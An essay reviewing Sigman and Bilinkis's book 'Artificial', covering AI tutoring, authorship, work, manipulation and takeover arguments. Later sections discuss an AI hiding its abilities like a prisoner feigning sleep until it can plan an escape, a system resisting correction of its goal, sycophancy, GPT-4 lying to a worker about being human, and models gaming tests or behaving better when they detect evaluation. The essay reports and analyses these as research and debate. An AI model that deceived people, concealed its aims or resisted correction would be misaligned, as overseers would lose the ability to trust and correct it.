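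Sigman had studied this kind of conversation himself. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, and so an area of 4, and asks an uneducated slave for the side of a square twice as large. The slave doubles the side to 4, but that makes the area 16. He then tries 3, which gives 9. Socrates finally gets him to look at the diagonal. Four copies of the original square make the large one of area 16, and a diagonal drawn across each copy cuts it in half. The four diagonals enclose a tilted square of area 16/2 = 8, as required. In general, for a square of side a, Pythagoras' theorem gives

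d² = a² + a² = 2a²,

so the square on the diagonal d always has twice the area.

In *From ancient Greece to modern education* (2011), Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, including Sigman, put Socrates' 50 questions to present-day adults and adolescents. Most answered much as the slave had 2,400 years earlier, and where he went wrong, the vast majority made the same mistake, although many others were possible. When asked afterwards to double a square of a different size, almost half could not do it, even though they had just followed the whole argument.

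It would help to know how many would have succeeded after a plain explanation, and half is a reasonable result for a single lesson. Still, the study is a reason for caution about Sigman's advice. Socrates' questions needed only simple sums, so a pupil could answer each one correctly without seeing why the method works. GPT Tutor also led students forward in small steps, and they finished many more exercises but did no better in the exam.

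Sigman's sparring partner differs from both in that the person has to direct the conversation. Socrates knew the answer and chose every question, whereas an adult testing an idea against a chatbot decides what to ask and when to disagree. That takes some knowledge of the subject, and beginners have little. A useful check for them is the one Goldin's team used, trying a new problem without help.

### Creation and authorship

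Sigman is relaxed about machines that make art. He told Martínez Ron that all human creativity builds on the work of great predecessors, and that authorship has never been clear. Somebody laid the last stone of Chartres Cathedral, but it would be odd to call that person its author. He would like people to treat AI as a tool or a muse, not an adversary. He never saw the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov as a loss for humanity, because to him the human ability to write programs had beaten the human ability to reason unaided.

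He is right that borrowing does not disqualify a work. But the comparison with the cathedral leaves out the grievance of most of the writers and artists whose work trained the models, who had no say, unlike the masons at Chartres, who knew what they were building.

Some evidence also suggests that using AI for inspiration gives people similar ideas. *PAUSE* cites a 2024 experiment in which novice designers using the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who had a simple image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures. In 421's *How to Use AI Without Losing Your Cognitive Sovereignty*, an Argentine writer describes a design class that spent 20 minutes on a problem with generative AI and 20 minutes on it with only paper. The students loved the polished web pages the AI made but could not explain the decisions behind them. On paper they produced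 fifteen or twenty connected ideas, which disappointed them, although they had chosen every one. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the comparison between the car and the bicycle.

Bilinkis cares more about authorship than Sigman seems to. He said on the podcast that he kept ChatGPT out of *Artificial*, even though it could perhaps write better than he does, because he wanted the book to be his. He might enjoy a wonderful text by someone else, but he would not feel like its author. The essay writers who used an LLM in Kosmyna's experiment also felt less like authors, and Stanković and colleagues sensibly point out that this may be because they had written less.

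One question in the blurb for Sigman and Bilinkis's book is whether things made by people will become more valuable. Bilinkis first predicted that people would go on appreciating human authorship, then said he was not sure how much he would care about it in work other than his own. People do seem to care about it in personal messages. According to *PAUSE*, a 2023 study found that recipients who suspected AI had helped write an email trusted the sender less.

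In October 2023 Sigman said that AI could not yet write a book like *Artificial*, which was true of the chatbots of the time. By late 2026, an AI agent given the authors' earlier work, a pile of sources and a plan can research, draft and revise a popular book of this length in their style. This advance took about three years, within the range of two to ten that he had considered. The agent would still need the authors for what only they know, since any personal story it invented for them would not be true. Sigman, for example, told the interviewer that showing his mother how the AI worked had reminded him of the day she first took him to see the sea.

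### Work and purpose

*Artificial* raises familiar questions about employment: whether new jobs will make up for those that disappear, what will happen to wages, and whether the future holds the leisure that the ancient Greeks dreamed of or mass unemployment and poverty (p. 120). More distinctively, the authors expect AI to strike at "the deepest part of humanity" (p. 123). Earlier AI did mainly operational tasks, while LLMs also do work that requires creativity and ingenuity. People regard intelligence as what defines them, so the authors think people will ask what they are here for once intelligence is no longer rare.

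Machines have often taken work that gave people pride and standing. AI affects a wider range of people, and they have no obvious kind of work to move into. A nineteenth-century weaver's children could move into office work, which depended on reading and judgement. Bilinkis told his podcast host that there is no safe haven if one looks 50 years ahead, because he thinks computers will be able to do everything.

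Bilinkis found some comfort in chess, which is thriving even though many people expected it to die once computers could beat the world champion. Spectators now follow matches with a computer showing them the best move, and he is more moved than before when he watches a limited human being struggle to find it. His host drew on the philosopher Bernard Suits, for whom a game is an activity whose obstacles the players accept for the sake of playing. A climber who loves mountains will refuse a helicopter to the summit, but someone who needs a medicinal herb from there to cure a friend will take it.

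Most employers pay for a finished program or a translated contract, and will accept whatever gets it to them faster and more cheaply. So chess gives good reason to think that people can find meaning in doing things that machines do better, but little reason to think that they can earn a living from them. A few professional chess players do so because others want to watch them, but accountants, for example, have almost no such audience.

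## The dangers: misuse, manipulation and machines that set the rules

Sigman and Bilinkis consider some outcomes worse than unemployment. In *Artificial* they also discuss AI as a weapon, the effect of conversational machines on mental health, and machines that humans can no longer control. When they speak separately, Sigman tends to play these dangers down, while Bilinkis says more about how each could happen.

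### People against people

In 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave some of the most alarming warnings about AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing it to an alien species, coming from California rather than outer space, that might cure cancer but would take control of the world from humans. El Cronista reported his argument that democracies have more to fear from AI than authoritarian regimes do, because they depend on public conversation, which AI could take over.

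Martínez Ron asked Sigman whether he agreed with Harari that AI could endanger democracy and had hacked language, humanity's "operating system". Sigman said it could happen, but added that history is full of hacks and tragedies and that people don't need AI to destroy their own principles and values. He also acknowledged that AI gives anyone who uses it against humans great power to manipulate them.

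That concession matters more than the reply. AI may still make it easier to ruin a democracy, even though people have always been able to do so without it. A government that wanted to tailor its propaganda to each citizen used to need many writers, some of whom might have refused or talked to a journalist, but with an LLM it needs only a few engineers.

Bilinkis also said on the Multiverses podcast that he worries more about "human stupidity" than "computer intelligence". He thinks AI can be very dangerous well before it reaches human level. His host gave the example of a caller who sounds exactly like an employee's mother and asks for the password to a nuclear site. The host hoped people would have AI bodyguards to screen such calls.

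Bilinkis's larger fear is about countries, and he bases it on the history of the atomic bomb. By his account, the United States had three bombs in 1945, with more on the way, but dropped only two because they were enough to show Japan that fighting on was pointless. No other country had the bomb yet, and the Americans could have used more to stop anyone else from building one, but they chose not to. Other countries then got the bomb, and the certainty of mutual destruction has so far kept everyone from using it again. Bilinkis thinks that the first country to gain a decisive AI, perhaps the United States or China, may conclude from this history that it should immediately try to keep its rivals from getting one.

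The history only partly fits his argument, because American restraint was not simply a missed opportunity. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and for much of that time the United States had few bombs. Its leaders could not be sure of finding and destroying every Soviet laboratory, and trying would have meant a new war against a recent ally.

A bomb also either works or doesn't, whereas AI improves gradually, and competitors have often matched a leading model within months. Such a short lead would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into military power very quickly. The country in second place might still have nuclear weapons, and attacking it would then be close to suicidal unless the leader's AI could first locate its submarines or disable its missiles.

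The motive Bilinkis describes is real, though. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, trying to deny a rival the technology through licences instead of bombs. The chips are roughly comparable to enriched uranium because they are scarce and very hard to make, but a finished model is a computer file that a spy can copy.

A country that is behind also has a motive to act. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any project that looks likely to give a rival a monopoly, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. If so, the most dangerous time may come before anyone has a decisive AI, while Bilinkis expects the danger to come afterwards.

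His host was more hopeful and suggested that OpenAI had created a kind of equilibrium by giving many people access to ChatGPT, so that they could get used to dynamite before anyone gave them an atom bomb. Early access gives people time to learn, but it is a poor substitute for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence involves a few governments that can usually tell who attacked them, whereas a fraudster with a chatbot may be one of millions, so nobody knows where to retaliate.

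### Machines that people love

Bilinkis doubts that machines would use violence if they ever came to dominate humans. A person can trap a less intelligent animal, perhaps with pheromones as bait, and he thinks the equivalent bait for humans is love. TikTok has already "hacked" the part of the mind that seeks entertainment. People fall in love for slightly different reasons, but he thinks those wouldn't be very hard to work out either, and people in love will do almost anything. If computers decided to make humans fall in love with them, he thinks nobody could stop it.

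A machine could choose an appealing appearance, such as a panda's, to help it win people over. Bilinkis pointed out that people adore pandas and fear grizzly bears, and like squirrels but not rats, although the animals in each pair look fairly similar.

He exaggerates how easily the method would carry over from entertainment to love. A video app gets feedback every few seconds, when the user watches or swipes, while love takes longer and gives fewer clear signals. But chatbots collect much more information about a person than a video app does, because people tell them things. People may become attached even to a chatbot with little skill. Eliza, the imitation psychotherapist, mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

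The argument doesn't need a computer that decides to seduce anyone, either. A badly chosen value function, the measure that people tell a machine to maximise, can do similar damage. Suppose that a feed must choose between two videos. A viewer would watch video A for 10 minutes and afterwards rate it 2 out of 5, and would watch video B for 6 minutes and rate it 5. A system told to maximise minutes picks A, even though the viewer would regret it. The company could instead use

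score = minutes + w × rating,

where w is the weight it gives to the viewer's own opinion. A then scores 10 + 2w and B scores 6 + 5w, so B wins only if w is more than 4/3. Below that, the viewer still gets the worse video, and the company can truthfully say that it takes ratings into account.

Training a chatbot on user ratings can also cause problems because people like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT fawn over its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the same way, a company that rewards a chatbot for approval or for the time users spend with it could produce a charming and possessive companion without anyone intending it.

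Generated video could also make feeds worse. Bilinkis, who likes tennis, noticed that TikTok sometimes showed him the same remarkable point several times because several people had uploaded it. The app could choose only from videos that people had made. He expects it to be far more powerful than anything so far once it can generate a video for one viewer with everything that viewer finds addictive.

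In their chapter on psychology, Sigman and Bilinkis hope that conversational AI can detect mental illness early. Sigman's own research on speech and psychosis gives this hope some basis. But according to Miranda Baires's summary of the chapter, they also worry about constant demands for sensitive information, platforms that encourage an obsession with looks and popularity, and a false sense of connection. They point to the rapid rise of anxiety, panic attacks, eating disorders and depression, especially among the young, and conclude that people have much to gain and much to lose from AI (p. 152).

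The rise in these disorders is weak evidence about chatbots, since it began long before ChatGPT and researchers still disagree about how much of it social media caused. Another difficulty in the chapter is that a program that can predict a breakdown from someone's words can use the same data to identify when that person is easiest to exploit.

More direct evidence about attachment to chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had. The people who used it most each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more, so the experiment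 doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It had around 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

That is a lot of people attached to a product that its maker can change overnight. They are also a very small share of users, so the attraction is nothing like the irresistible force Bilinkis imagined. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and companion apps designed for romance may well create more attachment.

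Neither author rejects affection for machines altogether. Bilinkis had invested in a company that aims to let people talk to a digital version of someone who has died, and he regretted the questions he had never asked his grandparents, who emigrated from Europe to Argentina between the wars. Sigman told Martínez Ron that he would recreate his grandfather's voice and stories but would not want to see him, because he wouldn't find the image believable. Such a product could comfort bereaved people, but it would also be an unusually effective way to sell them things, and a company that charged a subscription would have a financial incentive to prolong their grief.

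The main defence Bilinkis proposes against manipulation is awareness. He said people cannot get rid of their biases but can learn about them and act against their instincts, and he could not understand why Argentine schools don't teach what TikTok does to the brain. Yet minutes earlier he had compared digital entertainment to chocolate cake, which people overeat even though they know it is bad for them. If that comparison is right, teaching people about the apps will help less than changing what the apps maximize.

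### The most intelligent species

Chapter 11 has a section called "The most intelligent species sets the rules". Together with an earlier passage on page 60, it makes roughly this argument:

1. Humans are not especially fast, strong or hardy, and they rule other species through intelligence.
2. Machines will probably become more intelligent than humans, and may reach a point where they can redesign their own networks, training and code.
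3. The most intelligent species sets the rules.
4. So machines will probably end up setting the rules.

"Probably" translates the Spanish word *seguramente*, which can mean anything from "very likely" to "surely". The authors allow that machines may obey people during the machines' "childhood", but write that afterwards "it will be they, and not we, who set the rules". On page 60, the authors say people are right to fear something that could decide "whether we go loose, on a leash or in a cage".

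Bilinkis himself complicated the first premise on the podcast. He said a baby from 10,000 years ago, raised today, would be indistinguishable from modern children. If so, human power over other species has grown enormously while intelligence has hardly changed, and most of that growth came from culture, the knowledge people accumulate and share. A machine slightly more intelligent than any one person would not necessarily be able to overpower eight billion people with armies and the means to switch it off.

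But AI starts with much of human culture, because it learns from what people have written, and thousands of copies of a model can work together. Sigman partly recognized this when he told Martínez Ron that an AI able to make altered and fitter copies of itself would begin to resemble a species, a collective that can make its own decisions. The premise probably holds if we revise it to state that humans rule through both intelligence and cooperation, since machines could have both.

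The idea of self-improvement in the second premise goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes, predicted an "intelligence explosion". Its speed depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If a round takes t months and each later round takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then all the rounds together take

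t + tr + tr² + … = t / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

With t = 12 and r = ½, the total never exceeds 24 months, however many rounds there are. If r is more than 1 because the easy discoveries come first, each round takes longer than the last. No real process could go through endless rounds, since experiments take time and need chips and electricity. But AI now writes much of the code that developers use to build its successors, so the loop has at least begun, although people are still involved.

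The third premise is the weakest, because intelligence is an ability and implies no wish to dominate. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and many of them would hate to. According to a Live Science article about the writer Gregory Stock's book on AI, a future AI would also have no need to get rid of humans, because they are so useful. But humans could lose that usefulness, as horses did when engines became cheaper.

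The standard reply is that a machine doesn't have to love power to seek it, because almost any goal gives it a reason to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. If the feed that maximizes minutes could plan, more computing power would help it predict what viewers will watch. It would also gain more minutes if the company never corrected its value function, because the corrected system would show video B and lose 4 minutes each time. It would therefore have a reason to prevent the correction, even if it didn't resent the people making it.

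This argument shows that a reason exists but doesn't show that a machine would act on it. An ordinary feed picks the next video and makes no long-term plans. A program with a small task and a deadline gains little from taking over a data centre. Developers can also train a system to accept correction, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that this training holds in a much more capable system. The danger is greatest from machines that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build them.

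Bilinkis rejects the comparison with aliens because humans create machines, and he expects them to resemble their makers in some ways. LLMs learn a good deal of human morality from text, but they can also learn the rest of human behaviour from it, including how people have treated less intelligent species.

*Artificial* also discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them, and may protect itself only if this conflicts with neither duty. Miranda Baires notes that nobody can guarantee that an AGI would follow these laws. Many of Asimov's stories are about how such laws go wrong. A more basic problem is that neural networks contain no line of code where a programmer could write a law and be sure it governs everything else.

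### The prisoner who pretends to sleep

Bilinkis thought a conscious computer might hide what it was, or pretend to be less clever. He explained why to his host with a thought experiment from the book. Someone goes to bed and wakes up in a jail cell, with no idea how or why, while people move around outside. If the prisoner can resist the urge to scream, the best thing to do is pretend to be asleep, note how many guards there are and how and when they open the doors, and reveal nothing until there is a plan.

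Any system, conscious or not, would have the same reason to hide if it had a goal its keepers would object to and understood its situation well enough. A prisoner pretending to be asleep looks the same as one who is asleep, so the experiment is useful for showing why good behaviour is hard to interpret.

Developers do have advantages over ordinary jailers. They can put the same model in a thousand slightly different test environments, read much of the reasoning it writes down, and examine some of what happens inside the network. An LLM also normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone gives it a memory. But its training data includes a great deal about how AI systems are contained, and quite possibly this thought experiment.

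Sigman was much calmer when Martínez Ron raised a case of real deception. In a test that OpenAI reported in March 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on an odd-jobs website for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was a person with poor eyesight. Sigman compared AI to children, who learn to deceive very well and have to break some rules before they learn the consequences. He said that learning is more than applying literal rules and always involves exceptions and nuances.

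The comparison is good on one point, because deception can come with general ability and does not require malice. But children usually learn the consequences of lying from people they love and must keep living with. If training penalizes a model for lying, the model may learn to be honest, or to lie only when nobody is checking.

OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research studied this in 2025 by training OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. This large drop supports Sigman's optimism. However, the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made it behave better, so it may account for some of the improvement. Developers were still catching models gaming their training tasks in late 2026.

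### How soon, and what to do about it

Martínez Ron also asked about the authors' statement that humanity's days as the most intelligent species seem to be numbered. Sigman replied that numbered days are not necessarily few. He said we know those days will end, but not that the end is imminent.

The distinction is correct, but it was more reassuring in 2023. By late 2026, several prominent forecasters and leaders of AI laboratories thought machines would probably match human experts at nearly all intellectual work within about two or three years. They may be wrong, and people who build AI have reasons to exaggerate its prospects. But an answer that assumes there is plenty of time now needs a better argument for that assumption.

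Humanity could also lose first place without going extinct. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay on the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considers a future in which humanity survives but no longer has a monopoly on higher thought. Sigman's phrase applies equally to that future and to a catastrophe.

Argentine experts disagree about the danger too. In August 2026 Nicolás Martorell, a neuroscientist at the University of Buenos Aires who studies what happens inside AI models, told De Ambrosio (2026) in *Hay mucho pesimismo en la misma comunidad que hace las IA* that there is great pessimism among the people who make them. Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, took the other side in October, when he discussed the danger to humanity with Menghini (2026) in *No hay evidencia* ("There is no evidence"). That claim is fair if it means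 that no AI has yet threatened humanity's survival. But models have deceived people in tests, which is some evidence about what more capable ones might do.

*Artificial* came out during a public argument over whether to slow AI down. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people, including Harari, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Italy blocked ChatGPT. Terrasa (2023) reported in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* that other scientists rejected such alarm, and the article's headline carried the view that stopping development is not the solution. Miranda Baires cites the letter when discussing Sigman and Bilinkis's fears, but the reference is the reviewer's own. There is no known statement by Sigman or Bilinkis for or against the pause, and no known proposal by them for a law or treaty on AI.

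Sigman and Bilinkis's known advice is mostly for individuals, teachers and whoever first meets a conscious machine. Bilinkis wants people to limit their time on apps and to build trust with computers early. None of this would restrain two governments racing to build a decisive AI, which is the danger he describes in most detail. He credits mutual fear with keeping humanity alive since 1945, but governments also agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. His comparison with nuclear weapons is a good argument for seeking similar agreements on AI before anyone has a decisive lead.
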